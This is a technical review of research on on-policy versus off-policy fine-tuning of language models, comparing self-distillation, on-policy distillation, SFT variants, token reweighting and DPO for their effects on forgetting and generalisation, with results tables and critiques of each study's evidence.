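The test of new knowledge used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters that happened in 2025, after the model's training data ended. Some questions asked about the articles directly. The out-of-distribution (OOD) questions, such as which countries required humanitarian aid that year, needed the same facts but did not mention the events.

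| Method | Direct questions, every detail correct | OOD questions |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 0% |
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Starting model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

The 18-point gap on indirect questions is the best out-of-distribution result for SDFT. But the gap can't be attributed to on-policy data alone, because the SFT model learned from written answers, while the SDFT model learned from a teacher's probabilities.

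SDFT also helped when the demonstrations contained no reasoning. On medical questions, Olmo-3-7B-Think started at 31.2% accuracy with responses of about 4,600 tokens. SFT on bare answers shortened the responses to about 3,300 tokens and lowered accuracy to 23.5%. SDFT kept them at about 4,200 tokens and raised accuracy to 43.7%, because the teacher was given the answer but still reasoned in its usual way.

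SDFT depends on a model that learns well from its prompt. On chemistry, it did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points better with 7 billion parameters and seven points better with 14 billion. It also did poorly at turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", which made sense only for the teacher. To stop this, Shenfeld and colleagues had to leave the first few tokens out of the loss. Training took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long.

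### The same teacher with a different author

Shenfeld and colleagues also had the same demonstration-conditioned teacher write the tool-use training text in advance. Students learned less from this fixed text than from on-policy training, whether they trained on the teacher's tokens or its full next-token probabilities. The comparison measured accuracy on the new skill but did not measure forgetting.

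*Disentangling Self-Distillation* tested the same choice between student-written and teacher-written text in 1,200 runs, crossing it with the KL direction and the value of α. The median difference in retention was under one point. The choice affected learning more, and in the opposite direction from the tool-use result. On tasks that contradict a model's habits, such as arithmetic in base 9 when the prompt doesn't mention the base, the gain was a median of eight points higher with teacher-written text than with student-written text. A model that always calculates in base 10 seldom writes text in which the teacher can reinforce the new rule.

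With an external teacher, whether the student or the teacher wrote the training text again had little effect on forgetting. Piskorz and colleagues distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers into 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown. The best average accuracy was 72% with on-policy text and 73% with off-policy text. With either kind of text, scores on older benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁵ and fell by 11 to 14 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less at nearly every rate.

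With reverse KL as the loss, it did matter whether the student or the teacher wrote the text. Forward KL gave 71% to 73% accuracy in every combination, but accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72% and was higher with student-written text. The gradient formulas help explain this. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001, with the rest on one other token, the gradient on the first token's score has a size of about 0.9 with forward KL and 0.009 with reverse KL. The reverse KL gradient is smaller because it weights each token by the student's own probability. Teacher-written text often leads to positions where the student gives the right token a low probability, and the student learns very little from reverse KL there.

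On harder Countdown puzzles, students trained on their own text did better than those trained on off-policy text, with both KL directions. Since nothing else differed, this is fairly clean evidence that on-policy data can improve out-of-distribution generalisation. However, the evidence comes from one type of puzzle, and the advantage did not reliably persist after a later stage of RL.

Response length may account for some of the disagreement. In *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) distilled larger Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter model using mathematics problems. For the same number of training steps, student-written text raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 points more than teacher-written text. The advantage was 3.55 points in the half of the runs that trained on up to 4,096 tokens of each response, which implies almost no advantage in the other half,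 which trained on only 128. Imitation theory predicts this pattern because errors can build up more in long responses. Teacher-written text could still take less compute, since a developer can store the teacher's answers and probabilities and reuse them.

A student can also forget less when it writes only part of its training text. On SDFT's chemistry task, *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (2026) reports an average drop in older abilities of about 6.6 points with off-policy text and 4.5 with on-policy text. Responses that combined tokens from the student and the teacher gave a drop of 1.4 points and the highest accuracy on the new task. Mixing in the teacher's tokens makes the text less on-policy, so this result suggests that staying on-policy is not the main protection against forgetting.

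### A student that forgot less than its teacher

*SFT, RL, and On-Policy Distillation Through a Distributional Lens* (nrehiew, June 2026) tested whether on-policy text protects a student from forgetting even when the teacher has forgotten a lot. In its code-editing task, the model must fix a bug in a function without rewriting anything else. The test used kinds of bug absent from training, and LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, measured how much of its earlier ability the model kept.

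nrehiew trained one teacher with SFT and another with RL, then distilled each into a new student on-policy. In the table, "unneeded rewriting" is a normalised edit distance, where lower is better.

| Model | Unfamiliar bugs fixed | Unneeded rewriting | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT teacher | 77.5% | 0.450 | 28.6% |
| RL teacher | 79.2% | 0.063 | 32.0% |
| Student of the SFT teacher | 80.0% | 0.059 | 29.7% |
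| Student of the RL teacher | 78.7% | 0.055 | 31.4% |

The SFT teacher had learned to edit sparingly on familiar bugs but rewrote far too much on unfamiliar ones. Its student edited sparingly on unfamiliar bugs too, about as well as the RL teacher did. nrehiew concludes that the source of the text matters a lot and the teacher matters less than expected. One possible reason is that distillation used the SFT teacher only on the training bugs, which it handled well. The size of the student's improvement is less certain, because the post reports the same score for the SFT teacher, 0.450, on two different measures of its edits, which may be a copying error.

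The evidence on forgetting is weaker. nrehiew reports that RL caused no meaningful forgetting, so the RL teacher's 32.0% can stand in for the starting model's score, which the table leaves out. By that estimate, the SFT teacher lost 3.4 points and its student lost 2.3. Both kept most of their programming ability, and the 1.1-point difference between them could be chance because each result comes from a single run. Like Thinking Machines, nrehiew did not train a student on the SFT teacher's own text, so the teacher's probabilities might explain the result just as well as on-policy sampling does.

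### When the teacher has read the solution

A self-teacher that is given the answer can pass on habits that make sense only when the answer is available. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, studied a method similar to SDFT, in which the teacher is given a correct solution to a mathematics problem. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length, got about 40% worse on AIME 2024 after this training, but improved slightly with GRPO.

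Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the student expressing less doubt. On 100 difficult problems, the model wrote about 13,000 tokens per response, including 183 words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". When its prompt contained the full solution, it wrote 1,900 tokens, including nine such words. A student that learns to imitate this confident style stops checking for mistakes, although it still makes them.

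They then used SFT to separate the effect of the style from the effect of on-policy training. The model wrote two sets of 800 correct responses, one with the solution in its prompt and one without.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 92.2% |
| SFT on responses written without the solution | 51.0% | 90.9% |
| SFT on responses written with the solution | 20.2% | 65.5% |

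The confident style also did serious harm in off-policy training, so on-policy sampling isn't the cause. On-policy sampling doesn't offer much protection either, because a student that writes all its own text can still learn harmful behavior from the teacher's scores. Performance also fell, though by less, when Kim and colleagues ran GRPO with a penalty on words that express doubt.

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found relative drops of up to 17% on competition mathematics across five reasoning models. To separate the effect of the teacher's knowledge from that of self-teaching, they also tested larger models as teachers. On-policy distillation from a larger teacher improved the models, but giving the same kind of teacher the solution reversed the gains. The teacher with the solution penalised tokens where the model began to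 reconsider, while the teacher without it supported them.

Differences between the tasks may explain why SDFT succeeded with Olmo on medical questions despite these failures. Kim and colleagues point out that self-distillation has done best where training and test problems are alike, as in a chemistry dataset with only six main question types. In their experiments, it quickly reached high training scores on sets of up to 128 mathematics problems while shortening the responses, but performance on unfamiliar problems suffered most when the training set was small. Doubt is more useful on new types of question than on familiar ones, where it helps little.

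A moving teacher can make the problem worse. In Kim and colleagues' runs, updating the teacher at a rate of α = 0.05 produced shorter responses and lower scores than keeping it fixed, because a more confident student produced a more confident teacher. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* found that gains rose with α up to a point that depended on the task and the model, then fell. At the highest rate, 0.25, Qwen did no better on any task than before training. SDFT's good results with a moving teacher are therefore compatible with Kim and colleagues' bad ones.

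### Unstable training

Training can also fail because the student's next-token probabilities become too spread out or too concentrated. Entropy measures this spread, and is high when many tokens are plausible and zero when only one is. *Stabilizing On-Policy Targeted Guidance in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that giving the self-distillation signal too much weight produced a sudden rise in entropy, followed by collapse. The teacher shares the student's weights, so its entropy can rise too and make the problem worse. *E²-OPSD* (2026) describes a related "entropy overshoot", in which forward KL keeps pushing the student towards guidance that it cannot fully learn because only the teacher is given the answer.

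Reverse KL can cause the opposite problem. In Zhao, Xin and colleagues' long training runs, entropy fell almost to zero and responses grew towards the length limit. The best student, trained with reverse KL, scored about 45% on MATH500 after distillation but dropped to 36% during later RL, while one trained with forward KL rose from 40% to 45%.

Thinking Machines call reverse KL "unhackable", arguing that a low value always means behaviour the teacher would favour. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a counterexample in which students drifted into long, repetitive responses. The teacher rarely wrote such text, yet scored it highly. A likely reason is that once a passage starts repeating, more repetition is the most probable continuation. Leaving unfinished responses out of the loss, or starting from an SFT checkpoint, reduced the problem. The same study found that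 successful distillation made the student more likely to produce correct answers but didn't increase the number of problems it could solve at least occasionally.

### Matching the teacher or earning a reward

Having a teacher supervise the student's own outputs may not be enough, even when training is stable. In *On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO*, Prabhakar, Pan and Ankisettipalli (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The student produces rankings instead of text, but it can still learn from its own rankings or from those of another source. The scores below are for 11 unfamiliar sets of queries, where 1 is a perfect order.

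| Training | Whose rankings | Signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.712 |
| Listwise distillation | Fixed data | Teacher's scores for the whole list | 0.721 |
| Pairwise distillation | Fixed data | Teacher's preferences between pairs | 0.742 |
| On-policy teacher matching | Student's | Teacher's probabilities | 0.739 |
| Off-policy GRPO | Teacher's | One reward per ranking | 0.736 |
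| On-policy GRPO | Student's | One reward per ranking | 0.767 |

On-policy teacher matching beat listwise distillation and roughly equalled the other two off-policy methods, pairwise distillation and off-policy GRPO. The large gain appeared only when the student produced the rankings and also received a reward for each complete ranking, with the reward based on the teacher's relevance scores. On familiar queries, listwise distillation, pairwise distillation, on-policy matching and on-policy GRPO all scored between 0.748 and 0.762, so the advantage was mainly in out-of-distribution performance.

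Most of these runs used a single random seed, so the gap of 0.003 between pairwise distillation and on-policy matching is weak evidence of a real difference. On a broader set of 126 tasks, on-policy matching scored 0.666, ahead of both offline methods (0.656 and 0.652) but behind on-policy GRPO (0.681). For this model, on-policy data helped modestly with teacher matching and more with a reward.

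## Experiments that make fixed data resemble the model's own output

If models forget less and generalise better when the training text is close to what they would write themselves, making a fixed dataset more like the model's own output should improve plain SFT. Researchers have tried having the model write new answers, having it rewrite the existing ones, and keeping the existing text but giving less weight to tokens that are unlikely under the model. They usually keep only the new answers that are correct, so an improvement may come from this filtering rather than from the model having written the answers.

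*Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested all three approaches by fine-tuning Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B on short Python tasks (MBPP) or competition mathematics (MATH). In one variant, the model wrote many answers to each problem and the researchers kept correct ones. In another, the model rephrased the reference answer after reading it. In the third, the model trained on the reference answers but skipped every token to which it had given a probability below 0.4. Each cell below gives the relative change on the trained task, then the average relative change on other tasks, in per cent.

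| Training text | Llama, MBPP | Llama, MATH | Gemma, MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | −2.2 / −34.7 | −17.8 / −14.1 | −21.8 / −38.2 |
| Reference answers, rephrased by the model | −9.6 / −5.3 | 4.8 / −1.1 | −4.7 / −3.2 |
| The model's own correct answers | 1.6 / 3.1 | 9.6 / 0.3 | 5.7 / −8.1 |
| Reference answers without the unlikely tokens | 3.2 / −0.2 | 6.4 / −0.3 | 0.0 / 0.4 |

All three changes reduced forgetting in every column, as predicted. The baseline was weak, though, since training on the reference answers made the models worse even at the task they were learning. Training on the models' own answers, sampled once, also did far less harm than in *Retaining by Doing*, where Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. Wu and colleagues used LoRA and, for MBPP, only 374 training problems, so their models may have drifted less.

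### Writing new answers at every step

In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted reasoning models to reach the same answers with less text. They started from GRPO and removed most of it. They first dropped the KL penalty, because a program can check both correctness and length, so there is no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. They then dropped the division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can inflate updates when all the responses are about equally good, and the subtraction of the group's average reward. A response earns a reward of 1 if it is correct and at most 3,500 tokens long, and 0 otherwise.

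This leaves the SFT loss on short, correct responses that the model has just written, which is essentially Reinforce with 1–0 rewards and a length limit. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and average response length for two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models.

| Training | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 10,178 | 73.3% | 8,199 |
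| SFT on the model's own concise answers, collected in advance | 55.6% | 7,892 | 71.6% | 8,089 |
| RL with a length limit | 56.8% | 2,806 | 69.7% | 4,188 |
| On-policy SFT | 59.9% | 2,186 | 72.8% | 2,454 |

On-policy SFT was more accurate than this RL method and produced shorter responses. It also needed only about 30% of the training time.

To test whether the samples had to be fresh, Zhao, Chen and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model with only occasional sampling. In each of seven rounds, they sampled eight responses per question, applied the same filter, and trained on the result for one epoch before sampling again. Each round covered as many questions as 50 steps of the continual version. On MATH-500, continual sampling quickly shortened the responses and preserved accuracy, while occasional sampling shortened them only modestly and substantially reduced accuracy.

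The model wrote all the text in both versions, and the filter was the same, so neither authorship nor correctness can explain the difference. Length fell less with the stored batch because its examples keep their old lengths, while continual sampling supplies shorter examples as the model's responses get shorter. The drop in accuracy is more surprising, since Iterative-SFT resampled only once per epoch and still prevented most forgetting. It may be another case of the sampling error that Thinking Machines suspected.

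The results also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At 1.0, sampling follows the model's probabilities exactly. Text sampled at 0.3 and 0.6 is more probable under the model than its ordinary output, but training on it made responses too short and lowered accuracy. Very likely text can therefore misrepresent the model's distribution, because it leaves out the less likely things the model sometimes writes. Higher temperatures made training unstable.

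All five benchmarks test mathematics, which was also the training subject, so these results don't show whether on-policy SFT protects other abilities.

### Replaying answers to old tasks

A developer can also use the model's own text only to protect old skills, while teaching new ones from ordinary fixed data. In 2024, a method called self-synthesized rehearsal already had models generate practice examples for this purpose. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested a newer version on TRACE, a sequence of eight tasks that includes summarising meetings, completing Python code and simplifying German news. After each task, their method works as follows:

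1. The model writes one answer to each of a set of prompts from earlier tasks.
2. Each task's usual metric scores the answers.
3. The best-scoring prompts and answers go into a replay buffer.
4. The next round of SFT mixes the buffer with the new task's data.

Backward transfer is the average change in a task's score between the end of training on that task and the end of the whole sequence, so a negative value means forgetting. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the replay budget is a percentage of the new task's data:

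| Training | Replay budget | Final average score | Backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | None | 55.02 | −13.93 |
| SDFT | None | 61.23 | −1.00 |
| SFT with reference answers replayed | 1% | 62.57 | −4.27 |
| SFT with the model's best answers replayed | 1% | 65.45 | −2.29 |
| SFT with reference answers replayed | 10% | 66.08 | −1.37 |
| SFT with the model's best answers replayed | 10% | 65.92 | −0.65 |
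| SFT with the model's worst answers replayed | 10% | 65.01 | −3.47 |

The fall in forgetting from 13.93 to 0.65 points came mostly from replay in general. Replaying the reference answers at the same 10% budget achieved about 95% of the reduction, with a slightly higher final score. The model's own answers had a clearer advantage at a 1% budget, where they cut the remaining forgetting by 46% and raised the final score by almost three points. SDFT forgot less than either kind of replay at 1%, but learned much less about summarising meetings.

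In the last row, the source stays the same and the filter changes. Replaying the model's worst answers caused more forgetting than replaying the reference answers, so using the model's own text was not enough to reduce forgetting. In interpreting this test, Chen, Zhu and colleagues credit the on-policy distribution in their abstract but call the filter decisive in their discussion. The second conclusion fits the evidence better.

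The filter can also work without checking correctness. At the 1% budget, the researchers also selected the answers to which the model gave the highest average log-probability, without using reference answers. Backward transfer was −2.08 and the final score was 65.11, about the same as when they selected answers with the task metrics. This version did worse on one set of arithmetic problems, where the model was confident in wrong answers.

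Because the model writes only one answer to each prompt, both filters also select prompts. The buffer therefore favours questions the model already handles well. Replaying the reference answers to those questions would separate the effect of the prompts from that of the wording, but the study reports no such run.

### Rewriting a correct solution

When a model can't solve a problem, it has no correct answer of its own to train on, but it can still rephrase one it is given. *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2024) introduced the rephrasing method that Wu and colleagues tested. *Selective Self-Rehearsal* (2024) trained the model on its own answer when that was acceptable and on the reference answer otherwise.

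A rephrased solution can look like the model's style to a human reader and still contain tokens that the model would hardly ever choose. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards On-Policy SFT*, tried to avoid this with Hinted Decoding. At each token, the same model makes two predictions. The plain one uses only the question and the response so far. The hinted one also uses the correct solution and an analysis of it that the model has written. The method mixes the two:

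log p = (1 − λ) · log p_hinted + λ · log p_plain + constant, with λ = β · H, capped at 1

H is the entropy of the hinted prediction, and β is a setting. When the hinted prediction is confident, as it might be for the next number in a calculation, λ is close to zero and the solution determines the token. When several words would fit, λ is larger and the model's prediction without the hint has more influence. The model writes the final answer without the hint, so a faulty derivation tends to produce a wrong answer, which the researchers can detect and discard.

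In one example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to add up the squares of an equation's solutions. By itself, it found the solutions with the quadratic formula, squared each one and made an arithmetic mistake at the end. With Hinted Decoding, the response began the same way but switched to the identity x₁² + x₂² = (x₁ + x₂)² − 2x₁x₂, which led to the right answer.

Making the text more typical of the model makes it less likely to be correct. On problems that this model had failed eight times, rewriting with β = 0, which is ordinary rephrasing, always gave the right answer. At β = 3, 96% of the answers were right. At β = 10, the text was about as typical of the model as its normal output, but 54% of the answers were right.

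In the main experiment, the model tried each problem in a mathematics dataset once. Zhang, Liu and colleagues kept its correct responses and used Hinted Decoding to rewrite DeepSeek-R1's solutions to the other problems. The last column averages two tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Competition mathematics | Other mathematics | Retention tests |
|---|---|---|---|
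| None | 33.5% | 52.3% | 61.8% |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 30.1% | 48.3% | 59.9% |
| SFT on the model's own correct responses only | 33.9% | 52.8% | Not reported |
| DPO | 34.5% | 52.4% | 59.8% |
| SFT with ordinary rephrasing | 35.1% | 52.4% | 60.3% |
| SFT with Hinted Decoding | 36.6% | 53.4% | 60.3% |

Training the model on its own filtered responses raised its scores by only about half a point. Hinted Decoding added nearly three more points on competition problems, but it also let the model train on problems it had failed, which filtering removes. Ordinary rephrasing also covers those problems, so it is the better comparison. By that comparison, making the text more like the model's own output added 1.0 to 1.5 points.

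Even that estimate is uncertain. In the paper's appendix, Hinted Decoding improves the same model's score on competition problems by 0.5 points instead of 3.1. Retention there is 56.9% for SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and 61.2% for Hinted Decoding, which would be a much larger benefit than in the table. The researchers also chose their benchmarks after testing, keeping those on which at least two offline RL methods had improved results. They did not compare Hinted Decoding with online RL.

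### Giving unlikely tokens less weight

Reweighting leaves the text unchanged. It also needs no correctness filter, so any benefit must come from how the model learns from the text. In-Distribution Finetuning (IDFT), also from *Towards On-Policy SFT*, multiplies each token's usual SFT loss by a weight:

φ = log p + H

weight = p^γ, with γ = exp(−φ)

Here p is the probability the model gives to the training token, and H is the entropy of its prediction at that position. For tokens the model samples itself, log p averages −H, so φ averages zero however predictable or open the context is. A strongly negative φ means the token is surprising even given the model's uncertainty.

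Suppose the training token has a probability of 0.05. If the model assigns equal probability to 20 tokens, H is log 20 = 3.00 and log p is −3.00, so φ is 0, γ is 1 and the weight is 0.05. But if the model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a different token, H is 0.20, φ is −2.80 and γ is about 16.4. The weight is then 0.05 to the power of 16.4, roughly 5 × 10⁻²², and the model learns essentially nothing from the token. If the training token is instead the one with a probability of 0.95, its weight is 0.96. Plain SFT would give all three tokens a weight of 1.

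Reducing the weights also makes the updates smaller, which by itself can reduce forgetting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues therefore tuned the learning rate separately for each method. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a fixed set of mathematics solutions. Its average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks rose from 34.1% to 34.6% with SFT and to 45.9% with IDFT. Its average on the two retention tests fell from 56.5% to 55.4% with SFT but stayed at 56.5% with IDFT. Dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which uses p itself as the weight, raised the mathematics average to 44.6% but lowered the retention average to 54.9%.

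This approach seems to work less well when the training text is very unlike the model's own output. When trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did no better in mathematics with DFT than with SFT, and its retention score was almost four points lower with DFT.

*One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents reweighting as a form of on-policy learning. At each position in a fixed solution, the model samples 256 candidates for the next token. Candidates that match the training token get a reward of 1, and the others get −0.1. The next prefix always comes from the training text, so the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

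After training on 5,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 45.6% in mathematics with One-Token Rollout and 37.0% with SFT. On unfamiliar tasks, it scored 68.5% in coding and 31.6% in general reasoning with One-Token Rollout, compared with 65.6% and 30.4% with SFT. One-Token Rollout's advantage was smaller for three other models, at 1 to 2 points in mathematics and 0.3 to 1.7 points elsewhere. The 8-billion-parameter model scored lower in general reasoning after training with either method, falling from 34.0% to 32.5% with One-Token Rollout and to 31.1% with SFT.

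An ablation by Ming and colleagues weakens their claim that on-policy data produced these gains. When non-matching tokens receive zero reward, the method is a noisy estimate of DFT, because the share of samples that match the training token approximates p. This version kept almost all of the advantage over SFT in mathematics, so the gains seem to come mainly from down-weighting unlikely tokens. The method and SFT also used the same learning rate, so smaller updates might explain some of the difference. Ming and colleagues did not run an RL baseline.

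The learning rate also affects the masking results. When Wu and colleagues lowered Llama's rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 1 × 10⁻⁷, plain SFT's performance drop on other tasks shrank from 34.7% to 1.6%, and performance on the Python task rose by 1.3%. Masking prevented forgetting at both rates and produced a 3.2% gain at the higher one, so its main benefit may be that it allows a higher learning rate. On Gemma, masking a random quarter of the tokens also reduced the drop on other tasks, from 38.2% to 8.6%. Choosing the least likely tokens accounted for the rest of the improvement. This suggests that unlikely tokens contribute to forgetting, although perplexity predicted damage poorly in diagnostic tests on other data.

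The method in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation* also uses the teacher's probabilities. Each token's weight is

p_student / (p_student + p_teacher)

A token with a probability of 0.1 under the student and 0.9 under the teacher gets a weight of 0.1. A token with the same probability under both models gets a weight of 0.5, however low that probability is. In Zhang, Yang and colleagues' experiments with a 3-billion-parameter student model, this reweighting scored 4.6 points higher than SFT on MATH500 and an average of 3.7 points higher on three outside sets of competition problems. These results roughly matched those of on-policy distillation, although about two-thirds of the gain on the outside sets came from three extra correct answers on a 40-question test.

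### What likely text cannot teach

A token that contradicts a confident prediction may be noise or a difference in style, but it may also be the correction that the model needs. IDFT can't distinguish these cases, and it gives all such tokens almost no weight. In the study by Wu and colleagues, masking prevented Gemma from forgetting anything, but the model didn't measurably improve on the Python task. Training Gemma on its own correct answers improved its performance on that task by 5.7% and reduced its performance elsewhere by 8.1%.

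In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested when this trade-off is worthwhile. They compared the SFT loss, −log p, with the loss −p, which weights each token's gradient by its probability. For a training token with p = 0.01, the size of the gradient on that token's score is 0.99 with the SFT loss and 0.0099 with −p, so the model learns from that token about a hundred times more slowly with −p.

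In mathematics, where the starting models gave the training tokens an average probability of about 0.8, the −p loss worked much better than SFT. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 36.5% with it and 22.7% with SFT. In medicine, where the average probability was about 0.5, the two losses performed about equally well. On puzzles with text drawn in unusual character-based fonts, which the models had not seen in pretraining, the average was about 0.01 and plain SFT worked clearly better. The base-9 arithmetic tests in *Disentangling Self-Distillation* fit this pattern, since teacher-written text worked better than text that followed the student's habits.

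Even in mathematics, ignoring too many surprising tokens during training can discard useful information. Zhang, Liu and colleagues replaced IDFT's smooth weights with a cutoff and trained Qwen2.5-7B only on tokens with φ above it. Average accuracy was 52.5% with a cutoff of −10, which keeps nearly all tokens, and 59.1% with −5. It fell to 55.7% with a cutoff of −1, which also removes moderately surprising tokens.

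## Experiments on preferences and values

Most of the experiments so far trained models on tasks with checkable answers. Developers also fine-tune models to be helpful, honest or cautious, where a prompt rarely has one correct response, only better and worse ones. If a model writes only mediocre responses, it may not learn much from training on them. A value learned in one setting also may not carry over to others.

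### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the better one. If y₁ is the better response, y₂ the worse one and π₀ the starting model, the loss is

DPO loss = −E( log σ( β · [ log( π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x) ) − log( π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x) ) ] ) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

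DPO starts from the same optimal policy as Chen and colleagues' derivation for RL with a KL penalty, π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β · log Z

Z is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between two rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choice, a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)). This probability depends only on the difference in rewards, so DPO can learn from recorded choices without a separate reward model or sampling text.

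The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other, so its effect on what the model writes depends on whether the model was likely to write either response. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A about 60% of the time and with B about 40%, while C and D each have a probability of 0.01%. If the training pair prefers B to A, a hundredfold rise in the ratio of B to A makes the model write B 98.5% of the time. If the pair prefers C to D, the same hundredfold rise lowers the loss by the same amount (from 0.69 to 0.49 with β = 0.1), but it could raise C to only 0.1% and lower D to 0.001%. The model would still write A or B 99.9% of the time. In a real network the responses share parameters, so training on C and D would also affect A and B, but in ways the loss doesn't control.

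Pairs that the model wrote avoid this problem. However, if response C is excellent and A and B are both poor, the model's own pairs will almost never include C, so they can only teach it whether to prefer A or B.

### When the best responses are rare

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) made an early case for on-policy sampling in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They mainly varied how recently the model had written the text it trained on. The model wrote a batch of responses, a reward model scored them, and the model then trained on them 64 at a time. Every update used new text when the batch held 64 responses, but when it held 256, the later updates used text from an older version of the model.

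Their synthetic tasks rewarded responses by length alone, so the best response was known:

- When shorter was better, the starting model seldom wrote the best responses. Fresher sampling reached short responses in fewer updates.
- When the best length was 203 tokens, the average in the dataset, freshness made little difference.
- When shorter was better and most of the preference data was also much shorter than the model's usual responses, the gap in favour of fresh sampling was larger than in the first task.

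Freshly sampled text also worked better in a test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model on general instructions. Tajwar and colleagues conclude that on-policy sampling helps most when the best responses are unlikely under the starting model, and that fixed data can work well when they are already likely. They found a separate benefit from what they call a negative gradient, where training lowers the probability of worse responses as well as raising that of better ones. DPO does this even on fixed pairs, but SFT on the preferred responses does not.

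Some reuse of old responses did no harm. PPO, an RL method that limits the influence of stale responses, worked about as well with eight updates per batch as with one. A simpler method, SFT on the best of several samples, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more.

Length is easy to learn this way because a response only ten tokens shorter than usual already gets a slightly higher reward. The model can approach the best responses in small steps, much as partial credit made the jigsaw puzzles learnable. A model whose responses never show any trace of a desired quality gets no such gradual rewards to learn from. In the Pythia test, the starting model also wrote the fixed data, so the result doesn't show how on-policy text compares with text from a stronger model.

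### Weaker models and other models' pairs

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, made that comparison and found that the result varied by model. Each model went through two rounds of DPO. The fixed pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many models. For the on-policy pairs, the model being trained wrote new responses in each round. PairRM, a ranking model, chose the better response in both kinds of pair. The table gives each model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in per cent.

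| Pairs in each round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Fixed | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| Own | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Fixed, then fixed | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Fixed, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then fixed | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, Llama gained three times as much from its own pairs as from the fixed ones, while Zephyr gained less than half as much from its own pairs as from the fixed ones. After a round on fixed pairs, though, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own pairs and only 3.0 from more fixed ones. Phi-2 hardly improved from either kind, and its own pairs made it worse in the first round.

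Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing preference training into two stages. In the first, the model hasn't yet learned the judge's preferences and needs varied examples, which its own writing can't supply. In the second, it needs good examples close to its best work. They tested this by training Zephyr on pairs written by Llama, which were better but less varied than the fixed pairs. In the first round, Llama's pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, about the same as Zephyr's own pairs (5.6) and far less than the fixed ones (12.7). After a round on fixed pairs, Llama's pairs raised the win rate by 8.6 points.

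Llama's pairs are off-policy for Zephyr, so much of the apparent effect of on-policy data here comes from the data's quality and variety. Training on its own pairs still raised Zephyr's score by 12.5 points in that second round, about four more than training on Llama's pairs did, even though Llama scored slightly higher than Zephyr at that point. This difference is the clearest sign in the study that it matters which model wrote the pairs, apart from their quality and variety.

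The paper also offers a practical test for when to switch from fixed pairs to pairs of the model's own responses. PairRM compares the model's responses with the fixed ones, and the developer switches once the model's responses win more than half the time. At the start, they won 62% of comparisons for Llama, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, which matches the results of the first round. The test failed once, after Zephyr had trained for a round on its own pairs. Its responses then won 58% of comparisons, but the fixed pairs still helped more. Switching can also lower the win rate sharply. With SLiC-HF, another preference method, Llama's win rate fell from 28.9% to 12.7% after a round on fixed pairs followed by one on its own pairs.

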